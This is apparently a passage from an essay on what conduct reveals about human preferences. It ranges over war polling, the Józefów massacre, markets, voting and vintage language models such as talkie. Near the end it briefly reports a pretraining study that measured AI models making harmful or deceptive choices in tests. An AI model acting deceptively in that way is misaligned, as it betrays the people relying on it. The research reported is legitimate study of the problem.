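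The estimate was 53%, compared with 68% when the researchers asked directly. Among the half of the sample less willing to take risks, it was 46%, compared with 66%. *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022) reports a second experiment with different data, which found a smaller gap, with 61% support on the list and 71% in answer to the direct question.

Even these gaps may be partly artificial. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, reported a similar test in Russia with a list of foreign leaders. Support for Fidel Castro came out nine points lower on the list than in direct answers, although Russians had no obvious reason to lie about him. People may undercount when lists are longer. But frightened respondents may hide their views even on a list, so the method can also miss dissent. The evidence still suggests that some Russians pretended to support the war and that a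 majority of those sampled sincerely supported it.

What they supported is less clear. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes polls in which overall support stayed fairly stable, but usually no official reason for the war had majority support. Some people may also have taken the question about "actions of the Russian armed forces" as a question about loyalty to the troops. A person can honestly answer yes and still wish the government had never started the war.

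### Józefów

Fear, mistrust and bad information explain many wars, but they do much less to explain the murder of unarmed villagers. In some atrocities, at least some of the people responsible wanted the victims to suffer or die. It is hard to tell who wanted this, even when the record is unusually detailed.

On 13 July 1942, the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 reached the Polish village of Józefów. They had orders to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and to shoot about 1,500 women, children and old people. *One Day in Jozefow*, by the historian Christopher Browning (1991), reconstructs the day from later interrogations of 210 former members. Most were from Hamburg, their average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

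Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the orders with tears in his eyes. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his captain berated him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others then joined him. A lieutenant had refused the day before and received a different assignment. Under 3% of the battalion took Trapp's offer. On a crude reading of revealed preference, the other 97% preferred to kill.

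More men dropped out once they knew what the killing was like. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, some stayed near the trucks and looked busy, and some shot past their victims on purpose. One stopped when he found that he was shooting a mother and daughter from the German city of Kassel. According to Browning, a fairly significant number avoided shooting or gave up, but most of the men assigned to shoot went on until evening.

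The record does not support the usual excuse that the men had to obey. The lieutenant who refused openly was later sent home and promoted. Others who refused got extra guard duty and missed promotions, and officers considered one of them "no man". These penalties were mild compared with prison or a firing squad, so a man's choice to stay is better evidence of what he wanted than a conscript's choice to report for duty. But the men could not have known that morning how mild the penalties would be. They had also only just learned what the task was, and had to decide in front of everyone they served with. Trapp let men opt out instead of asking for volunteers, and, as with pension plans, far fewer people may opt out of something than would decline to opt in.

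### Two explanations of the same killings

When investigators questioned the men in the 1960s, many said they had not heard the offer or couldn't remember it. One said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Another said he had been too cowardly to refuse. Two who had refused said they had businesses at home and did not care about promotion. Browning concluded that conformity and careerism influenced at least some of the men. Almost no one mentioned antisemitism, and the investigators rarely asked about it, so Browning left open how much it had mattered.

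The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen also relied on postwar investigations, but he argued at a symposium published as *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (1996) that the killers plainly believed killing Jews was necessary and just. In his account, most Germans had long accepted an antisemitism that called for eliminating Jews and their supposed power from Germany. By his count, 19 of the 28 prominent antisemitic writers who proposed "solutions" between 1861 and 1895 called for physical extermination. He also said that hardly anyone doubts the killers in Rwanda or Cambodia wanted to kill, and asked why people treat the Holocaust differently.

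| What men of the battalion did | If they wanted Jews dead | If they mainly wanted to fit in |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all ignored Trapp's offer | They approved of the task | They did not want to look weak |
| Many drank heavily and would not talk about Józefów | Killing at close range sickened even those who approved | They felt that they had done something terrible |
| They spent months hunting Jews who had escaped to the forests | They still wanted them dead | Józefów had hardened them |
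| Some helped to kill 78 Poles in the town of Talcyn | They despised Poles too, or wanted revenge | They would kill whomever their unit was killing |

Their background also fits both explanations. Hamburg was one of the least Nazi cities in Germany, and many of the men came from a working class whose politics had been anti-Nazi. Goldhagen could say that hatred of Jews must have been extremely widespread if even these men had it, while Browning could say that they did not need hatred to kill. Their silence about antisemitism doesn't show which explanation is right, because anyone facing prosecution for murder has good reason not to mention hating the victims.

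Goldhagen infers that the vast majority of Germans were prepared to kill Jews. If the battalion was typical, that may well be true on either explanation. But it is evidence of what Germans wanted only if hatred was the main reason. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the debate, *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*, points out that Browning's explanation is in one way more disturbing. His explanation suggests that most armed men from any country would probably obey such orders under a dictatorship in wartime.

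There is much less doubt about what the people who gave the orders wanted. Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader for the district, faced a shortage of trains and a broken railway line to the death camp at Sobibor. He could have left the villagers alone without giving anything up. Instead, he had them shot where they lived, and he put together units for such killings while Germany badly needed men in Russia. Revealed preference gives the right answer here, which is that he wanted the villagers dead and was prepared to use scarce resources to kill them.

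### Secrecy, resistance and later laws

People who hide what they are doing usually expect somebody to object. In July 1914 the German chancellor concealed how strongly he had backed Austria, partly because he feared that German socialists and the British public would turn against him. His secrecy is evidence of what he thought they wanted, and weaker evidence of what his own conscience told him. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history that nobody would ever write. He was proud of what he kept secret, so an AI that treated concealment as a sign of guilt would misread him.

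Euphemisms raise a similar problem. A captain at Józefów told some of his men to expect an "extremely interesting task", and Trapp afterwards spoke of "this Jewish business". Such phrases may show that the speaker found the plain words hard to say, but people also use them from habit, to keep secrets or to reassure others. Trapp also said that if the killings were ever avenged, heaven should have mercy on the Germans, which could express remorse, fear of revenge or both.

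Victims' resistance is the best direct evidence of what they wanted, and the many people who fled to the forests clearly wanted to live. But a lack of resistance should not be taken as consent. When the first shots came from the woods, the people in the marketplace let out a terrible cry, then became so quiet that it unnerved the policemen. Armed men had surrounded the crowd, with orders to shoot anyone who tried to escape. Killers also invent or exaggerate resistance to justify themselves. Two witnesses remembered Trapp telling the battalion that the Jews of the village had supported partisans.

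Later prohibitions show that a society has come to condemn an act, or at least wants others to think it has. The United Nations adopted a convention against genocide in 1948, but a government can sign a treaty without intending to do much to enforce it. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Hamburg prosecutor did not begin investigating the battalion as a whole until 1962. Fourteen men went on trial in 1967, and only five received prison terms, of five to eight years, which the courts later reduced. An AI that looked only at the laws would overestimate how much people wanted to punish the killers. If it looked only at the sentences, it might conclude that people hardly cared, when the leniency may partly reflect old evidence and rules that limited whom the courts could convict.

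These kinds of evidence are most useful when they agree and come from people with different interests. A victim's letter, a perpetrator's private admission and a stranger's protest can together show that an atrocity gave a few people what they wanted against the wishes of many others, but they don't establish what an AI should do about those few.

### Whether to count a wish to harm

Suppose an AI correctly infers that someone wants another person to suffer. This is an antisocial preference, a desire for another person's harm or subordination, and Harsanyi's rule against sadism and malice gives it no weight. He thought that goodwill towards other people is the reason to care about their preferences, and that it can't oblige anybody to help one person hurt another out of malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so his wish for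 food or shelter counts in full while his wish to see his neighbour suffer isn't counted.

Russell's proposal to count the victim's preferences as well works when few people want to do harm. Suppose each sadist gains half a unit of satisfaction for every unit the victim loses, and a cruel act makes the victim lose 10 units. With one sadist, the gain is 5 and the loss is 10, so the machine refuses to help. With three, the gain is 15, so the machine helps them. Harsanyi's rule gives sadistic preferences no weight, so the gain is zero however many sadists there are.

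In *Human Compatible*, Russell seems willing to accept something like this rule and let designers give no weight to the pleasure people take in others' suffering. He is less definite in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which lists the preferences of evil people among the open problems for his approach, alongside desires for things that are valuable only because others have less of them. The two are hard to separate, because a man who wants the largest house in the street will be just as satisfied if his neighbour's house shrinks. Harsanyi excluded envy too, but a machine that ignored every desire to do better than others would ignore much of what people care about.

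A rule against malice would also fail to exclude some of the desires that lead to wars and atrocities. A state that invades for coal does not want its neighbour's people to suffer, and would be glad to get the coal without a fight. If Browning is right, many of the men at Józefów wanted the respect of their comrades, which is normally a harmless desire, and Harsanyi's rule would not exclude it. If Goldhagen is right, the killers believed that Jews threatened Germany, so their desire to kill rested at least partly on a false belief, and correcting the belief might have removed it. In both cases, an AI should refuse to help mostly because of the weight it gives to the victims' wish to live.

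Some desires to harm also look legitimate. Poland tried and executed Trapp after the war. A survivor who wanted him executed wanted him harmed, and Harsanyi excludes desires that come from resentment, so hers might not count. It could count if she wanted justice and his death was only the means, but to tell justice from resentment, the designer has to decide whether he deserved the punishment.

The most serious objection is that the exclusion brings in a moral standard the machine did not learn from conduct. People have condemned cruelty throughout recorded history, but many condemned it only when the victims were their own people. A machine that learned its rule about malice from the majority in such a society might learn to protect neighbours and ignore foreigners. Harsanyi's argument from goodwill avoids that result because it doesn't depend on what the majority did, but for the same reason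 it would break Russell's rule against putting values into the machine.

The objection is correct, but it is not a good reason to count malice. Serving everyone's preferences equally is also a moral standard, and few societies have lived by it. An AI that accepted no standard from outside the historical record would have no reason to give the villagers of Józefów as much weight as the men who shot them.

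## What market outcomes are evidence of

A shopper buying bread is better able to show what she wants than a conscript reporting for duty. She can leave without buying, she knows roughly what she is getting, and she has a reason to choose carefully because she is spending her own money. An AI trying to learn what people want might therefore expect to learn more from purchase records than from war records.

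Prices seem even more promising, because each one reflects the choices of many people. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that nobody knows all the facts an economy depends on. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of a house that may soon be free. Statistics can't convey such facts to a central planner, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

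Hayek thought that prices pass on the part of this knowledge that other people need. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of it disappears. The price of tin rises, and thousands of people who know nothing about the cause use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too.

Hayek found it significant that users of tin do not need to know whether its price rose because of a new use or a lost mine. But an AI trying to learn what people want does need to know, because a flooded mine raises the price even though nobody wants tin more. The AI would have to look at both the price and how much tin people buy, which rises with a new use and falls with a lost mine. Price is also a poor guide to how much something matters, because it reflects the value of one more unit. Water is cheap where it is plentiful, but nobody would give up all their water for diamonds.

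### A pond and some goats

Suppose a seller auctions a tank of water during a drought. A rich man wants it for his ornamental pond, which would add 2 units to his well-being. A poor woman wants it for her goats, and keeping them alive would add 50 units to hers. Each coin he spends lowers his well-being by 0.01 units, while each coin she spends lowers hers by 1 unit, because she would otherwise buy food with it. He will therefore pay up to 2 / 0.01 = 200 coins and she will pay up to 50, so he gets the water. An AI that measured wants by bids would conclude that the pond mattered four times as much as the goats, even though the water would have added 25 times as much to her well-being as to his.

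In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness, stopped producing it because the African patients who needed it could not pay enough. By 2000 the same compound was on sale in the United States in a cream that slows the growth of facial hair. In 2001, after pressure from doctors and health organisations, the company agreed to make the drug for patients again and donate it.

The economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that a competitive market produces the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's well-being. He assumed that nobody can influence prices alone, that each purchase affects only the buyer, and that people value each further unit of a good less. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the value of an extra coin to that person, so people who value an extra coin less get larger weights. In the drought example, the rich man's weight is 100 and the poor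 woman's is 1.

A shopper keeps buying bread until the last loaf is worth as much to her as anything else she could buy for the same price. The value of that loaf to her, divided by the value of a coin to her, is the price of bread, which is the same for everyone. A planner who uses Negishi's weights would also make the weighted value of the last loaf equal for everyone, since otherwise moving a loaf from one person to another would increase total weighted value. So the planner and the market arrive at the same distribution.

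For example, suppose two people with identical tastes share an island that has 100 loaves and 100 bolts of cloth. Each person's well-being is ln(loaves) + ln(bolts), and one owns 90 of each. Neither can gain by trading, so they keep what they have. A planner would choose this outcome only if they gave the richer person's well-being nine times the weight of the poorer person's. With equal weights, the planner would give each person 50 loaves and 50 bolts.

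Nobody on the island chose these weights, though an observer could mistake them for the island's values, much as an economist might with the weights implied by a tax system. The weights depend on who owns what. If an inheritance had divided the property evenly, they would be equal, without any change in either person's tastes. A defender of markets can answer, with some truth, that property also comes from conduct, since people work, save and give things away. But people have also acquired property by conquest and by owning slaves, so its distribution doesn't show what everyone wanted.

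An AI could try to undo the weighting by multiplying each bid by the value of a coin to the bidder. That gives 200 × 0.01 = 2 for the pond and 50 × 1 = 50 for the goats, which is correct. However, purchases don't show how much more a coin matters to one person than to another. Most people would agree that a coin matters more to the poor, but the AI would need a further assumption to say how much more.

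### A valley that buys dear and sells cheap

A market total may not reflect any single set of wants, even one that weights people badly. Suppose the farmers in a valley own 12 sacks of grain and the weavers own 12 bolts of cloth. They trade with each other and with outside merchants, who set the prices. A bolt always costs 1 coin. The farmers want exactly 6 bolts, the weavers want exactly 4 sacks, and each group keeps whatever it doesn't need to sell.

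| | A sack costs 1 coin | A sack costs 2 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Sell 6 sacks | Sell 3 sacks |
| Weavers | Buy 4 sacks | Buy 4 sacks |
| The valley as a whole | Sells 2 sacks to outsiders | Buys 1 sack from outsiders |

The farmers and the weavers both choose consistently, but the valley as a whole sells grain when it is cheap and buys it when it is expensive. It ends up with 10 sacks and 14 bolts at the low price, and 13 sacks and 10 bolts at the high price. It could have afforded either basket at either price, so a single shopper who chose this way would violate Samuelson's condition. The valley's choices reverse because a higher grain price makes the farmers richer and the weavers poorer, which changes whose tastes most influence the total.

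Between 1972 and 1974, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that, roughly speaking, some population of consistent buyers could produce any pattern of total demand that meets three conditions: demand changes smoothly with prices, it stays the same if all prices double, and the value of what people buy equals the value of what they sell. An AI that sees only national totals therefore can't assume that they reflect one consistent set of wants, just as it can't assume this of majority votes.

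The theorem shows what can happen but not how often. Total demand does behave like one buyer's if, for instance, everyone would spend an extra coin in the same way. But even then, as the economist Alan Kirman pointed out in 1992, the imaginary buyer who fits the totals may prefer one situation to another when every real person prefers the opposite. An AI with records of each household's purchases could avoid these problems by not adding the purchases together.

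### Paying to switch off TikTok

Household records would still mislead an AI if one person's purchase made people who didn't buy worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether social media has this effect in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Their 2023 experiments involved more than 1,000 American college students. The main TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and a separate experiment covered Instagram and map apps.

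The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to switch off their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer would later draw a random offer, and a student who had asked for less could be invited to switch off and receive the full offer, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Next, students named their price for switching off if the other participating students at their university had been asked to do so too. Finally, they chose whether to switch off all participating students' accounts, including their own, and said how much they would pay or need to receive for this. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to compensate them, so that sympathy for them would not affect the choice.

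Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for users:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to switch off alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others have been asked to switch off too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay to switch it off for everyone | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 60% | 46% |

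The $55 and the $24 are consistent because they are based on different alternatives to using TikTok. A user who asks for $55 is comparing it with being the only one left out, and when she offers $24, she is comparing it with a campus where nobody has it. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the average user would be $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than if no student had it. Like the two states in the arms race, users do what is best for them given what others do, and many would prefer that nobody used TikTok.

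Among users who would rather live without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, so other people's use isn't the whole explanation. By contrast, only 5% of students would prefer a world without map apps, and on average users would have needed payment to switch them off for everyone. This suggests that the students weren't simply hostile to technology or confused by the questions.

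There are several reasons for caution about the exact figures. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in a draft of the published paper, report that only 57% of TikTok users agreed to take part. For Instagram, 39% of the users who refused would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the experiment probably overstates how much users in general dislike it. The campus-wide switch-off also never took place. The researchers had told students that it would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up, and no university reached that share. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments thought the chance of reaching it was about 45%, but each student's choice had only a small chance of deciding the outcome.

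The answers also depended on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% would rather have it switched off on campus for four weeks. A four-week break is different from losing the app permanently, and fellow students are only part of anyone's social life. Still, the study is good evidence that many people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

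An AI assistant serving one student would have no good reason to close her account, since she wants to keep it while her friends are there. But an AI advising the university should seriously consider that most users might welcome a break. That possibility doesn't settle whether the university should impose a break on everybody, because 40% of the TikTok users did not put a negative value on TikTok.

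### Voting to ban what one buys

In November 2018 Californians approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) compares the votes in 18,837 precincts with egg sales in local shops. In the average precinct, 62% voted for the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost about $1.37 more per dozen. *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley, 2026) puts the share of consumers buying cage-free eggs at 25%, which still leaves a large gap between votes and purchases.

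Eggs are one example and drinks containers are another. Vukina and colleagues mention that Michigan voters approved compulsory deposits on drinks containers by 64% to 36% in 1976, when less than 15% of the beer containers people bought were returnable.

Vukina and colleagues argue that such voters can be consistent. Suppose a woman would pay a hundredth of a cent for each dozen eggs from caged hens that she prevents from being produced. If she buys cage-free eggs, she pays $1.37 extra to prevent one dozen, which is far more than that is worth to her. A ban also costs her $1.37, but if 100,000 other people would each have bought a dozen eggs from caged hens, it prevents 100,001 dozen, which is worth about $10 to her. She therefore buys the cheaper eggs and votes to ban them.

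This model predicts a larger gap where cage-free eggs cost more and a smaller one where more people don't care about hens. The precinct data fit both predictions when the share of voters in right-leaning parties is used as a proxy for the share of people who don't care. But the price result only weakly supports the model, because a higher price would discourage purchases and widen the gap under almost any explanation.

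Woolley estimates that the median voter would pay about $20 a year for Proposition 12, including $17 for the collective improvement in how hens live. Purchases suggest that the typical consumer would pay only 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, so purchase data alone would leave out most of what the voter wanted. But the $17 is the total minus the private benefit, so it could include other reasons for voting yes, such as the pleasure of supporting a good cause.

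*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory study of what causes the gap, using real food and money. People chose between a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack with no animal products, and nothing. They then voted in groups of about five or fifty on whether to ban the cheaper cookie, and chose again if the ban passed. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that about 80% of those who had chosen snacks with caged eggs voted to ban those snacks, so the gap can't exist only because vegans and other people who don't buy eggs also vote.

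Ignorance seems to explain a little of the gap, but even when the labels were clear, the vote for a ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the market share of snacks made with cage-free eggs. Vukina and colleagues favour the explanation that people vote for a ban because it affects more hens than a single purchase does. If so, the gap should grow with the size of the group, but in the experiment it was larger in the small groups. That result also counts against the idea that people vote yes to feel virtuous, knowing that one vote won't decide the outcome, because one vote in a group of five often will.

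An experiment in which fifty people ate cookies is a poor model of a state of forty million, so it doesn't refute the public-good explanation. Lusk thinks people may have different preferences as shoppers and as citizens. His *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* summarises an internet survey of more than 3,500 people that he worked on with Bailey Norwood and Glynn Tonsor. Close to 20% said they would vote for laws to address a social problem but would not donate to the cause themselves. Their choices were hypothetical and fit all the remaining explanations about equally well.

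The right explanation matters to an AI that has both the receipts and the votes:

| If the gap exists because | The AI should conclude that |
|---|---|
| A ban achieves something no shopper can buy alone | Purchases and votes are both good evidence, but of different wants |
| Shoppers don't know how the hens live | The purchases rest partly on a mistake |
| Voting yes is a cheap way to feel virtuous | The votes exaggerate how much people would give up for hens |
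| People want different things as shoppers and as citizens | Someone has to decide which preference to serve |

Votes avoid one fault of markets, since rich and poor people get one each. But a vote doesn't show how strongly anyone feels, and a ban can be hard on people who were only just willing to buy. In the cookie experiment, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought nothing once the cheaper one was gone. The hens' interests affect both votes and purchases only as far as people care about them.

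### Choosing for everyone at once

A defender of learning from conduct can accept nearly all of this. Bursztyn and colleagues discovered the trap by giving students choices with money at stake, including one about what everybody would do, rather than by asking for their opinions of TikTok. Those choices revealed preferences that ordinary use of the app had hidden. On this view, people's conduct is still good evidence of what they want when they can choose the collective outcome, and the mistake is to treat market totals as if buyers had chosen it.

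This reply is mostly right. The stakes for each student were small, because any one of them was unlikely to decide for the campus, but the map apps show that the method doesn't always produce a wish to switch things off. Vukina and colleagues similarly treat the Proposition 12 vote as a real choice rather than a survey answer because it changed the law, although no single voter among millions could expect to decide it.

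People seldom get to choose whether a product exists in their community. A shopper can refuse to buy a car, but she can't decide how many cars her town has. Referendums, boycotts and local bans sometimes come close to offering that choice, and an AI should give them more weight than sales figures when it wants to know whether people are glad that a product exists. Most products have never been the subject of a vote or an experiment, and sales figures alone can't show whether buyers would prefer that a product didn't exist.

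## What language models take from the historical record

Unlike a sales ledger, the books and newspapers a language model learns from contain both accounts of what people did and what others wrote about it, including many complaints. In pretraining, the model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure does not reward the model for agreeing with the text.

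Suppose the training text contains 1,000 reports of slave auctions (the numbers here are invented). In 700 of them, all from planters' newspapers, the writer calls the auction orderly. In the other 300, all from abolitionist pamphlets, the writer calls it a crime. If nothing in the text indicates a report's source, a well-trained model will predict "orderly" 70% of the time. If the text includes a pamphlet's title page, the model will predict "a crime" nearly every time. The 70% is the planters' newspapers' share of the reports. It doesn't measure how many people approved of slavery or mean that the model approves. A model that had learned only the planters' view would predict the pamphlets badly, so pretraining favours learning both views.

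Models seem to learn moral distinctions as well as phrases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can read such distinctions from a model's internal activity, which suggests that a model can acquire them without anyone teaching it morality. But a model can know what people condemn and still do it, just as a swindler can know what an honest person would say and still lie.

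A prediction becomes an act when somebody uses it to make a choice. If a model continues a general's memoirs with an order to attack, it has predicted what the general would write, but if software carries out the order, that prediction starts an attack. It therefore matters whose words the model is continuing. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) describes experiments that put short stories about a decision-maker's past into a model's prompt. In five models, each additional story of a good deed made the moral choice more likely. In four, the effect was weaker if somebody else had done the good deeds. The experiments changed the prompt rather than the training, but they suggest that a model's choices depend partly on the character it is continuing.

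In post-training, the developer determines which character the model will normally play. The model learns from examples of good answers and from rewards for answers that human raters or other models prefer. After this training, a chatbot will usually condemn a slave auction when asked about it, but it can still write a planter's editorial in defense of slavery for a history lesson.

A model's usual character may not share the public's moral views. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgements of 116 short moral scenarios with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models gave more weight to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the Americans did. Each company's larger models were further from the public than its smaller ones. If models learned average opinion, the more capable ones should presumably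 have been closer to it. People who emphasise care and fairness may write more of the training text, or post-training may favour their views, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Who gets into the record

Russell conceded that books mostly describe kings, princes and elites, but said the machine would understand this bias because its designers would build it to interpret the evidence correctly. However, it is difficult to correct for the absence of people who left almost nothing behind.

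Suppose a country has 5,000 landlords and 95,000 labourers. One landlord in five publishes a text, compared with one labourer in a thousand, so there are 1,000 texts by landlords and 95 by labourers. Libraries keep 60% of the landlords' bound books but only 20% of the labourers' handbills. That leaves 600 texts by landlords and 19 by labourers, so 95% of the population wrote about 3% of the surviving texts. To represent both groups in proportion to their numbers, a designer would have to give each labourer's text 600 times the weight of each landlord's. Even then, the 19 labourers whose texts survived were probably not typical of labourers.

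Real collections are about as lopsided in their sources. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a language model they trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard Library's collections supply 97.7% of that text. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, supply 0.07%, although they are among the few sources in which servants and labourers speak at length. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the text is mostly American and British and leaves out other English-speaking regions and all other languages.

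Training models on texts in other languages will broaden their geographic coverage. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model trained on pre-modern works in Classical Chinese. But scholars and officials wrote most of what survives in that language, so adding these texts represents another country's elite more than its farmers.

Digitisation adds another filter, because a computer has to recognise the letters on a scanned page. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which presents a vintage model, reports that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Transcription software works well only on simple layouts and clean scans, so a crowded newspaper page or a cheap handbill is probably transcribed less accurately than a well-printed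 book.

Talkie was trained on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Private letters and diaries, often the best evidence of people's motives, get into such a collection mainly when someone has published them.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States. Unlike the historical models in ProgressGym, which began as modern models, talkie was trained on old text from the start. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same design and the same amount of computing. If the twins differ in their moral judgements, the most likely cause is their training text. So far Levine and colleagues have reported comparisons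 of the twins' abilities, but not of their values.

Some later knowledge got into talkie anyway. This can happen when an old book has a modern introduction or a library has recorded the wrong date. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The released version has picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues found the same problem in their model, whose training text was supposed to stop at 1913 but which gave an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the mistake to a series of volumes that the library had dated by the year the series began.

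Leaks of this kind seem to be small. Luo and colleagues tested talkie on 1,025 events after its cutoff, and it never gave both the correct year and correct further information. When they ignored the year, it got 0.9% right. They warn that later social values could also leak in, and that these are much harder to detect than facts about later events. A sympathetic remark about women's work, for example, could come from a modern introduction or from a reformer of 1910.

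Post-training is a more obvious way for modern values to enter. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to answer questions using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score how well its answers followed instructions, and trained talkie to favour the higher-scoring answers. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After post-training, the smaller version wrote in bullet-point lists. A tactful answer from the finished chatbot about a foreign people could therefore reflect either an 1859 etiquette manual or Claude's influence.

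Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the influence of modern models by requiring answers to use only words from a source text written before 1914, plus some common function words. Modern models still wrote some of the questions and selected the examples, so some of their influence remained.

### What vintage models say about right and wrong

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of talkie's moral judgements. It turns old survey questions into 12 unfinished sentences, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and abortion, which a model must complete with a judgement and a reason. One sentence, based on a Gallup question from 1936, is about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both of them. Talkie and a modern model, GPT-5.5, gave opposite judgements on 10 of the 12. Talkie called the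 death penalty for murder justifiable, and said that marriage between people of different races was unsuccessful because racial differences are hostile to harmony.

The 10 out of 12 result partly reflects how Yakura and colleagues chose their questions. They deliberately picked contested subjects, and for some they looked for questions on which opinion had changed a great deal. The two models would probably agree far more often on a random set of moral questions, including whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour.

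Talkie also may not represent the public of its time well. No national opinion polls of this kind existed before 1931, so Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's answers with the oldest polls they could find, from 1936 to 1969. Talkie's answers matched the majority's on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this result gives almost no reason to think talkie's judgements track public opinion. Opinion may have changed between 1930 and the polls, or the people who wrote books and newspapers may have disagreed with the rest of the public.

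Talkie's judgements also varied somewhat. The researchers drew 25 answers to each sentence and normally used the majority view, but the answers on euthanasia and on hitting children were split enough that they recorded the model as divided. GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side in 94 of 300 draws, until the researchers restricted its options. Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie model they used as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it is unclear whether Claude influenced the answers.

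People readily treat such a model's answers as evidence of what people in the past believed. In the main experiment, 240 British and American adults tried to predict the moral judgements of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Yet participants had mostly asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and few of its answers bore directly on honesty or kindness. Yakura and colleagues warn that the model extrapolates from what people wrote and preserved, and that its answers can't establish what people in 1930 believed.

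A historian's newsletter post, *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura), calls a language model trained on historical text a "simulated collectivity". The term is apt if it means a mixture of many writers, but misleading if it suggests that they had one mind. *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (The Decoder) quotes output from the model, talkie, that a second world war was unlikely because "The madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." Talkie can also produce details of that war, because some later text leaked into its training data. It gives the hopeful answer when it continues the hopeful writers of the 1920s, and a different one when the prompt draws on the later text.

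A family of models with different training cutoffs would be more informative than one model. Economic historians have trained such a family, called Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Asking each model the same questions about war could show how published attitudes changed after each world war, since the models would otherwise be mostly alike. The answers wouldn't show whether readers agreed with what they read.

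### Changing what a model reads

Vintage models differ from modern ones in so many ways that it is hard to tell which texts caused a difference in values. A more precise approach is to change only part of the training text. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules”* (2025) does this with 593 works of fiction from 1950 to 2019. The researchers further trained a modern model on the books of one decade at a time, then looked for changes in its answers about gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. The share of answers that put women in leadership roles rose from 8% with books from the 1950s to 22% with books from the 2010s.

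This shows that a fairly small number of books can change how a model portrays people. But the figure rose unevenly. It was only 4% just before it jumped to 12% in the 1990s, and readers in between are unlikely to have wanted women to lead less than readers in the 1950s had. Novelists may show the world as it is, as they fear it might be, or as publishers think it will sell.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues went further in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by changing the pretraining text. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behaved well reduced the share of harmful or deceptive choices in their tests from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after post-training but didn't disappear. The experiment shows that what a model reads about a kind of character can affect how it acts when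 it plays that character. It doesn't show that more histories of peace would make a model peaceful, because the documents were about AI, not human history.

### Models in simulated crises

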